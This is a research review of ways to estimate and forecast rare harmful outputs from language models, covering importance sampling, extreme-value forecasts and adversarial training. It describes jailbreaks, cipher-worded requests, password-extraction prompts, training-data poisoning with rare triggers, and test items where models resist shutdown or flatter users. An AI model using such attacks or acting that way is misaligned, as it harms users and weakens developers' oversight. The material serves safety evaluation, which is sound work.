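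They added a method based on multilevel splitting, a technique from physics that breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. For example, an event of probability 10^-9 is about as likely as passing 23 levels in a row with a 40% chance at each. Here the levels are values of the target's margin, its logit minus the highest other logit. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero.

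1. Start with 2,000 activations recorded from ordinary inputs.
2. Set a level that 40% of them exceed.
3. Delete the other 60% and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each activation by up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The steps also follow a fitted distribution that describes how common each activation is on ordinary inputs.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

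Which method is best depends on the cost of different errors. Parulekar and Liu's loss has a setting, α, for this. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is too low by some factor costs the same as one that is too high by the same factor. At α = 2, the loss is the one that Wu and Hilton used, apart from a small correction that keeps it finite at zero. Without that correction, the losses are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
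|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

With equal penalties, multilevel splitting had a lower average loss than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer model (17 against 67) and the four-layer model (28 against 47), and they nearly tied on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition had the lower loss on all three models (857 against 4,547 on the four-layer model, for example). Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. Multilevel splitting was closer to the truth overall, but some of its estimates were far too low.

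Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, while someone who must limit false alarms may prefer splitting. But quadratic logit decomposition does not reliably overestimate. An estimate a million times too high has a loss of less than 13 at α = 2, so an average loss of 857 must come from some severe underestimates.

The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest targets. A probability of 10^-9 is estimated from about four appearances in 4.3 billion runs, with a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer had the lower loss on every model at equal computation. Its advantage was mainly on the rarest of the remaining targets.

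Most of the severe underestimates by multilevel splitting seem to come from the distribution fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu tried different distributions for 12 targets on the hardest inputs, strings of hexadecimal characters. The estimates were at least 1,000 times too low in 92% of cases with a normal distribution, in 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution from their main experiments, and in none with still heavier tails. The choice of distribution made little difference on English text.

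Repeating the estimate would not reveal such an error. In a separate test with five runs per target, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. A developer who lacks the true probabilities has little basis for choosing the tails, because the tails describe activations that the ordinary sample does not contain. Some activations that the method reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

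The method also takes a lot of computation. By Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one estimate for one token takes about as much as running the two-layer model on eight million inputs. A token with probability 10^-5 would appear about 80 times in eight million runs, which is enough for a good direct estimate, and the same runs could be used to estimate the probability of every other token. For a token with probability 10^-9, ordinary sampling would need over a hundred times as many runs for the token to appear even once on average.

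Parulekar and Liu point to related work on wide networks with random weights, where calculations that use no samples can beat sampling, even for rare events. Nobody has yet shown the same for a trained language model.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Safety evaluations often draw only one answer to each test prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The requests contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. In the single-answer case, the model always picked the most likely token.

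| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one. A false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000 would account for the whole figure for Olmo. But false alarms are unlikely to explain everything, because the models differ widely and some of the flagged answers that Angell and colleagues print do help with the request.

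Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these probabilities from fewer answers. They sample from an altered version of the same model that gives harmful answers more readily. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they are less typical of the original model, so the importance weights become more uneven. From a range of versions, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the original model's harmful answers, because the number of answers needed grows exponentially with that divergence. The method requires access to the model's weights.

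The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. Angell and colleagues also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless prompts, and found that the method helped most when these behaviors were rarest.

The comparison covers only probabilities of about 10^-4 and above, because the reference for each request was a sample of 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose sample contained no harmful answer, which excluded 82% of the requests for Olmo. Even one harmful answer in 10,000 is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. The method also returned much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 on a request about demeaning someone because of their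 gender, but the reference samples were too small to confirm them.

Small changes in wording can matter far more than the accuracy of such an estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one rewording of the same request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher than for the original wording. The average over all 26 wordings is at least about 6 in 100,000, so a developer who measured only the original wording would have missed nearly all of the risk. Angell and colleagues also use the estimates and extreme-value theory to forecast risks on unseen prompts.

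### Rarer events

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful behaviour to build and choose the altered model, but there may be none if the failure is rare enough. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a copy of the model in many small steps. At each step, the copy writes text, and training adjusts the copy to raise a substitute score that is easier to optimise than the event itself. A KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original model and strengthens when the importance weights become too uneven.

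They tested this on more than 300 events, with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. To estimate the probability of such an event, a researcher can sample ordinary texts, add up the model's probability of producing the token next at each position until the token first appears, and average these sums across texts. Every text contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest events, these estimates, which served as reference values, had an error of about 1%.

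For events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the trained copies were on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 texts per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10^-7 on the smaller model were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. Ordinary sampling with 128 texts would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues also tried another research group's random-walk method, which found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

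These are the strongest results so far for very rare outputs, but they are for single tokens, whose probability can be measured without an altered model by adding up the next-token probabilities. Most real failures have no such shortcut. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest that the substitute score could reward any delete command, since the failure requires one. But if the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting them, training on this score might make overwriting less likely in the altered model, and the estimate would probably miss it. As Yang and colleagues point out, the KL penalty cannot recover failures that the score systematically leaves out.

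Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altered models altogether. The original model writes all the text, but the method changes how many answers it continues from each beginning:

1. Start a fixed number of answers, each with the same weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. After a few tokens, pause and group the partial answers by how they seem likely to develop. The grouping uses the model's activations early in the text and a harm score later on.
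3. Give each group about the same number of places. Copy partial answers in small groups, drop some at random in large ones, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Continue writing, and regroup at regular intervals.
5. Add up the weights of the finished answers that are harmful.

For example, suppose that 98 of 100 partial answers look harmless and two look dangerous. After regrouping, each group gets 50 places, so each harmless-looking answer has a weight of 0.0196 and each dangerous-looking one 0.0004. If a dangerous-looking answer turns out to be harmful, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate, instead of the 0.01 it would add under ordinary sampling. A poor grouping can increase the variance of the estimate, but the estimate is still correct on average.

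In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 × 10^-5. Each estimate used 14,336 answers. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time, while the best version of the new method did so about 3% of the time. But the new method's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10^-5, compared with 2.9 × 10^-5 for ordinary sampling, so it reduced the number of answers needed for the same precision by only about half. When the grouping was based on the harm score alone, the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

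In the same test, Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5. This is also worse than ordinary sampling, and far from a 10- to 20-fold saving. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of their own estimates was within about 4% of the reference. But with 40 runs, that average has a standard error of about 25%, so such close agreement is partly luck.

### What replaces the 1/p cost

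For importance sampling, Yang and colleagues derive a formula that shows where the savings come from. Let r be the share of the proposal's draws that are failures, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the original model's failures from the proposal's failures. With N draws, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

[(1 + χ²)/r − 1] / N.

In ordinary sampling, r is the failure probability p and χ² is zero, so the relative variance is about 1/(pN). If half of the proposal's draws are failures and they occur in the right proportions, the relative variance is 1/N, and 100 draws give a typical error of 10% whether p is 10^-3 or 10^-12. The developer still has to find such a proposal, and the difficulty of doing so depends on how well they can describe or search for the failure.

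A large χ² is hard to detect from the draws, as in the earlier example of a proposal that almost never produces requests written in a cipher. Yang and colleagues adjust their training according to how uneven the weights are, but warn that the observed weights cannot show that the proposal covers failures it has not produced.

Liu and colleagues produced an error of this sort by changing the definition of harm. They first built proposals for highly toxic stories, and the estimates were within 8% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples. The true probability rose from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4, but the two proposal-based methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. Most versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2%, because the original model had written all the answers it used. A developer who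 builds a proposal around familiar harms could make the same error without changing the definition, if the model also fails in a way nobody has thought of.

For Phi-4 on the original wording of the request above, the estimate is 5 × 10^-12. Dividing it by 20 gives a 95% lower bound of 2.5 × 10^-13, which holds even if the proposal is incomplete. If 10,000 ordinary answers contain no failure, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, over a billion times the lower bound. Quadratic logit decomposition and multilevel splitting on activations do not guarantee even a lower bound, because their assumptions about activations may bias their estimates in either direction.

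All these bounds apply to the answers that the judge flags as harmful. When the event is a single token, a computer can check without error whether it occurred, which is why researchers can test their methods at 10^-9. For harmful answers, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million makes a true probability of 10^-9 look like 10^-6, if the estimate counts those false alarms as often as they occur. If the judge does not detect some kind of harm, the estimate leaves it out however many answers the developer samples. People could check the few flagged answers by hand, but to find the harmful answers that the judge missed, they would have to search all the rest.

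## Forecasting the worst failures from smaller evaluations

If a developer tests a model on 1,000 random prompts and sees no harmful answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A model failing at that rate would give about 300 harmful answers to the next 100,000 prompts. More realistic prompts do not solve this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests models on prompts like those they will receive in use, also cannot estimate rates precisely once events are rare enough.

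The rule of three counts failures and ignores near misses. Two prompts may both get harmless answers even though one had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce a harmful answer.

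### Extending a line

The elicitation probability of a prompt, p, is the probability that the model's answer to it shows a specified behaviour. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then make a forecast in four steps:

1. Score all M evaluation prompts and rank them.
2. Assume that a share i/(M + 1) of all prompts score above the i-th highest.
3. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score for the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line.
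4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in use, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. For many distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of prompts above a given score eventually falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line.

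Suppose a developer scores 1,000 prompts, and the highest scores lie exactly on a line through the first two rows of this table:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^-8 | −2.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-4 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1% | −1.53 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 10% | −0.83 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 32% | −0.14 |

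Each row adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability. If the developer had drawn one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. But the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to have a 10% chance of producing one. If the line continues to fit, the chance of at least one harmful answer to those 100,000 prompts is about 44%.

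The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the one-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1.1%.

A few hundred sampled answers are too few to measure a probability of 10^-8. If the behaviour is a fixed text, the developer can calculate its probability exactly from the model's next-token probabilities. For other behaviours, Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used for this purpose.

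### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on four of its Claude models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to get an answer. The behaviour was one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The table converts the average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

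| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

(For the second row, the behaviour was a keyword within the sentence.)

The forecasts in the first row use evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to 22 with 1,000. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from the line were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for those from the normal distribution.

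In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a telling keyword. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest probability from the evaluation. These probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling, so the forecasts didn't have to extrapolate as far. When the highest probability was below 50% in evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% in three cases out of four.

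They also tested ordinary use, with about 100,000 system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model). The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option more likely than not.

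Finally, they used forecasts to decide which of two models should write attacks on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same model. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

Angell and colleagues found that their estimates for some harmful requests accurately predicted the average and worst-case risk on others. Their benchmark has only 313 requests, so the extrapolation was short. Jones and colleagues never tested a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and they always drew both sets of prompts from the same distribution. Forecasting from a million test prompts to a billion in use is also a thousandfold extrapolation, but it depends on a part of the tail that these tests did not cover.

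### Where the errors come from

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of this work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because many lakes in summer have a thin layer where the temperature drops abruptly.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes that the tail stays nearly straight up to the deployment size and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of prompt that fail worst in deployment.

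Suppose that, in the worked example, one prompt in 20,000 is written in a cipher and has a 90% chance of producing a harmful answer. The 1,000 evaluation prompts have a 95% chance of including none of these, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would then still be 10%. But the deployment will contain about five, so the true maximum will almost certainly be at least 90%. These prompts raise the expected number of harmful answers in deployment from about 0.6 to about 5.

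Schwarzer and Niekum define the forecast error as the forecast minus the highest score in deployment, and divide it into

noise + curvature − missing component,

plus a remainder that is small if the tail is close to straight.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, forecasts are noisy because the ten highest evaluation scores and the highest deployment score are all partly random. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the typical error is as large as that from misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of 25. In the worked example, an error of that size would change a forecast of 10% to 0.2% or 42%. Forecasts from ten scores are also too high on average, mainly because the rule i/(M + 1) makes the highest scores look less rare than they usually are, so the line climbs too steeply. If the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast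 would be right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove this bias exactly, but at the sizes above, no forecast that shifts and scales with the ten scores could reduce the mean squared noise by more than about half.

Curvature depends on the model and the score. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum tried five scores, such as the toxicity of a prompt and the length of the reply, on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Forecasts from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 were too high on average for four of the five, apparently because some of the scores flatten near an upper limit.

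A missing component always pushes the forecast towards being too low. If a rare kind of prompt makes up a share ε of the total, the chance that M evaluation prompts include none and N deployment prompts include at least one is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

This is the missed-event formula applied twice, and in the cipher example it gives 94%. The developer could remove a steady bias by adjusting the forecasts using past errors, but would still not know which deployments contain a kind of prompt that the evaluation lacked.

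All this assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If they do not, the difference between the two tails adds another error, which can be very large even when the KL divergence between the two distributions is tiny, as in Schwarzer and Niekum's construction earlier.

### Low forecasts on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

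These factors overstate the usual error, because they come from each model's worst deployment size and the evaluation set was very small. The forecasts can also err in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score for a 600-million-parameter model on a broader set of flagged prompts, and forecast for deployments ten times the size of the evaluation. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't rely on the method to err on the safe side, and can't choose a safety margin without knowing the shape of the tail.

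### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. Their main test is a game in which the system prompt contains a secret password and each user prompt is an attempt to extract it. The score measures the probability that the model's reply starts with the password. Each password is tested with 935 prompts, three of which are much more dangerous than the rest because a search algorithm has optimised them against the model.

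Training repeats the following steps:

1. Split each password's prompts at random into 44 for evaluation and 891 for a simulated deployment.
2. Fit a line to the ten highest evaluation scores and extend it.
3. Square the gap between the line and each of the highest deployment scores, and add up the squares. The weights in this sum count every tenfold range of deployment sizes equally.
4. Adjust the model to make the sum smaller, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original.

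Training could also make the forecast accurate by making the model riskier, for example by raising the scores of common prompts until the line reaches the rare ones. Without a safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The safeguard, an "improving-only mask", uses each score's part of the gradient only if following it would lower that score. A score can still rise because all prompts share the model's weights, so Schwarzer and Niekum also measured the risk directly. In early runs that used one split throughout, the mask lowered the risk but made the forecast worse, with a squared error of 6.4. Longer runs with a new split at every step lowered both the risk and the forecast error.

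In these runs, the squared forecast error on seven held-out passwords fell by a factor of about 60, averaged over ten runs. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 57 before and 1.8 after. Training the model directly to lower its scores, correcting the forecasts afterwards, and doing both each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. After such a drop, even a poor forecast would show a negligible risk, so the extra accuracy has little practical value for this failure. But the new method damaged the models less. On 16 ordinary prompts, the models trained for forecasting gave 14 to 16 normal answers, while the directly trained models gave 0 to 9.

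A model could lower this score by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 replies from each version of a larger model in a harder game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and neither trained version leaked it. Even if the replies were independent, the rule of three would exclude only leak rates above about 0.04%, so this test cannot confirm a drop of 40 orders of magnitude.

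The second main experiment used an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on traps. It was scored by regret, the expected shortfall from the best possible result. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. An evaluation set of 96 layouts therefore usually contained no dangerous layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the worst regret by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training for higher returns reduced the forecast error about as much, by a factor of 15, but reduced the worst regret by a factor of only 2.6. Correcting the forecasts afterwards increased the reduction in forecast error to a factor of 52 for the first method and 26 for ordinary training.

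The evidence from real user prompts is weaker. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly wrote asterisks. A gentler version of the training, which changes the scores as little as possible, left 79 of 80 ordinary answers normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, making the typical error 1.8 times smaller.

In both main experiments, the training data included the same rare kind of input as the test. The 33 training passwords had 99 optimised prompts between them, and the same algorithm produced the prompts for the held-out passwords. In another experiment, the evaluation and deployment sets contained different types of prompt. Training still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but the developer again had examples from the deployment side to train on. These results are not evidence that training makes an unknown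 kind of failure easier to forecast.

### What an evaluator gains

Extrapolating to unseen failures requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which evaluators can partly test. With 1,000 scored prompts, they can use 100 to forecast the highest score among the other 900. They can also check whether fitting the line to 20 scores gives a similar forecast to fitting it to 50. If these checks fail, evaluators have little reason to trust a forecast for 100,000 prompts. If the checks succeed, they support the line only as far as about one prompt in 1,000, and the forecast still assumes that the line holds for failures 100 times rarer.

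Forecasting also avoids a drawback of importance sampling, which works by producing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that producing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

However, no check on the evaluation scores can reveal a kind of failure absent from the evaluation set. The 1,000 evaluation prompts would probably give the same line whether or not the deployment included the cipher prompts. Even if the line is very straight, the rule of three allows a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation to make up nearly 0.3% of the prompts in use, and every one of them could produce a harmful answer.

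## Training experiments against rare failures

A developer needs millions of examples to find one-in-a-million failures in ordinary data. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by searching for failures or writing examples of them.

### Searching for an agent's failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated car that should not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that should not fall over. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes with random starting positions. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's entire training used.

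Their search uses data from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. From these data, a network learns to predict the chance of failure from any starting position. The search draws a batch of random starting positions, runs the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. The table gives the average number of episodes before the first failure, for the median of five agents:

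| Failure | Random testing | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid falls | 110,000 | 33 |

The median saving was a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. Finding a fall took about 77 hours of computing time with random testing and 76 minutes with the search, 70 of which were spent training the network.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictions for importance sampling. If f is the predicted chance of failure from a starting position, the best proposal distribution multiplies that position's normal probability by √f. A position that fails 1% of the time therefore gets ten times the extra weight of one that fails 0.01% of the time. To estimate the humanoid's failure probability within a factor of three at 95% confidence, the method needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller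 than the reduction for finding one failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every common way of failing. They checked the estimates against 20 million ordinary episodes, so these results don't depend on trusting the proposal distribution.

The search assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough if the new failures looked nothing like the old ones. This might happen if a language model learned an obscure cipher late in training and only then began to answer dangerous requests written in it.

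The researchers did not retrain agents on the failures they found. The closest they came was choosing among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those, while the directed method picked a version at least three times as reliable. A simpler search, which replayed starting positions that had caused falls in training, hints at what retraining might do. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of those positions but still fell from others.

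### Training filters on attacks

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier on the failures they found. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors, some using a tool that suggested wording changes, looked for continuations that described an injury but that the classifier would accept, and the researchers added these to the training data.

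Adversarial training doubled the time the contractors needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This is an improvement, but an attacker with twice as much time would find about as many failures as before.

On ordinary stories, a strict threshold had already reduced the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% before adversarial training. That was near the lowest rate Ziegler and colleagues could measure, since by the rule of three even confirming a rate below 0.003% takes 100,000 random tests without a failure. They could not tell whether adversarial training had reduced the rate further.

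Developers have since replaced much of the human effort with synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, for example about chemical weapons. Language models use the list to write many harmful and harmless requests and answers, so the developers do not have to wait for real users to make dangerous requests. Classifiers trained on this synthetic data then screen what users send and what the main model writes.

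In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version increased refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. If we treat the 3,000 hours as independent trials, the rule of three puts the success rate below one per 1,000 hours for testers of similar skill. Even a rate below that could produce many successes when the public tries, and a participant in a public challenge soon afterwards found a universal jailbreak.

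*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version of the system. Classifiers that need little compute, including some that read the main model's activations, screen all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to classifiers that need more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and gave strong protection in over 1,700 hours of testing.

These filters work well partly because their developers can say in advance which subjects are dangerous. The filters then need to detect a known kind of content in unfamiliar wording, which is easier than discovering an unknown kind of failure.

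### How many examples suffice

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that just a few hundred demonstrations of safe answers, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made a model substantially safer when it received ordinary harmful requests. With too many demonstrations, the model began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

The most relevant evidence on rare inputs comes from a study of attacks on training data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It found that a roughly constant number of documents can teach a model to produce a behaviour in response to a rare trigger, whatever the size of the training set. The effect therefore depends on the number of relevant examples rather than their share of the data. If the same is true of safe behaviour, a developer who trains on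 a hundred times as much text does not need a hundred times as many examples of refusing requests in a cipher. This agrees with the two-world bound, in which the cipher's rarity no longer matters once the developer can write the examples directly.

But the developer has to know the trigger to write examples of it. The finding also means that a few documents from an attacker could teach a harmful behaviour while barely changing the average training loss.

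### Training prompts and graded answers

The number of prompts can be a misleading measure of how much safety data a method uses. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested it with eight answers to each of 200 harmful requests, and counted an answer as unsafe if dangerous help appeared anywhere in it, including the reasoning. The starting model's unsafe rate was 15.4%.

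They first used GRPO, with these results:

| Different training prompts | Unsafe rate after GRPO | Change from the starting model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.3% | +5.9 |
| 50 | 23.7% | +8.3 |
| 100 | 19.5% | +4.1 |
| 500 | 17.4% | +2.0 |
| 800 | 16.6% | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.2% | −0.2 |

The rate falls as the number of prompts grows, but only to about where it started. In the 1,000-prompt run, the 95% interval for the change ranges from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.6. The smaller runs were exploratory, and Latif and colleagues did not match their training budgets, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of data size.

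They suggest that GRPO did badly with few prompts because it sometimes had no answer to reinforce. During training they added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so all eight answers that GRPO samples for a prompt may be equally good refusals, with none above average. They did not measure how often this happened.

The same problem is much worse for rare failures. If 1% of answers fail, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no failure. If one in a million fails, only about one group in 125,000 contains a failure, so almost no update trains against it. Adding more ordinary prompts would not change this proportion.

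Latif and colleagues had more success with ESPG, a method that used just 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Each step makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and scores each copy on ten prompts. It then moves the model towards the changes that scored well, and slightly back towards its original weights. ESPG lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%, a drop of 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points (95% interval). Without the pull towards the original weights, the rate was 13.8%, not clearly different from the starting rate.

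The full ESPG run used 30 prompts but 90,000 graded answers, or about 3,000 per prompt, whereas the 1,000-prompt GRPO run used about 19 per prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ESPG learns more from the same amount of feedback. The researchers also did only one training run for each method, used the same AI judge to grade training and test answers, and had already used the test prompts in earlier experiments. They did not measure whether the safer model refused more harmless requests.

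There is some evidence that the improvement extended to new wordings. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles, such as slang, appeals to authority and ciphers. According to a different judge, the original model complied with 58.8% of requests in the most effective style, and the ESPG model with 23.4%. But the measurement settings may have differed between the two models. All the models they tested rarely gave harmful answers to requests in cipher, but Latif and colleagues point out that the models may have failed to decode them. A more capable model might decode them and comply.

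These experiments concern failures that occur in 10% or 20% of answers to harmful requests. Their 1,600 test answers were too few to show whether training also affected a failure with a probability of one in a million.

### A small divergence on the wrong prompts

The GRPO run included a KL penalty, and the estimated divergence from the starting model stayed below about 0.0019 nats. Latif and colleagues explain why this estimate does not rule out large changes in how the model behaves in ordinary chat.

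By Pinsker's inequality, if the average divergence is κ nats per answer, the probability of an unsafe answer can change by at most √(κ/2). For 0.0019 nats, that would be about 3 percentage points. But the training log averaged the divergence over tokens, and answers were about 750 tokens long, so 0.0019 nats per token would add up to about 1.4 nats per answer. The limit would then be 84 percentage points, which is almost no restriction.

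Even an exact divergence for whole answers could not have limited how much the model changed in ordinary chat, because the log covered only prompts with the added safety instruction. Latif and colleagues removed that instruction for the final test, since users of an open model might not include it. In the earlier example, a large change on one prompt in a million still added slightly to the average, but here changes in ordinary chat added nothing because the average excluded those prompts.

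The model seemed to change outside the training prompts. Its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, partly because it left more problems without a final answer, though the evidence for this drop is borderline (p = 0.052). The study shows that the small divergence could not rule out an increase in harm, but it does not show that one occurred, since the unsafe rate in ordinary chat hardly changed.

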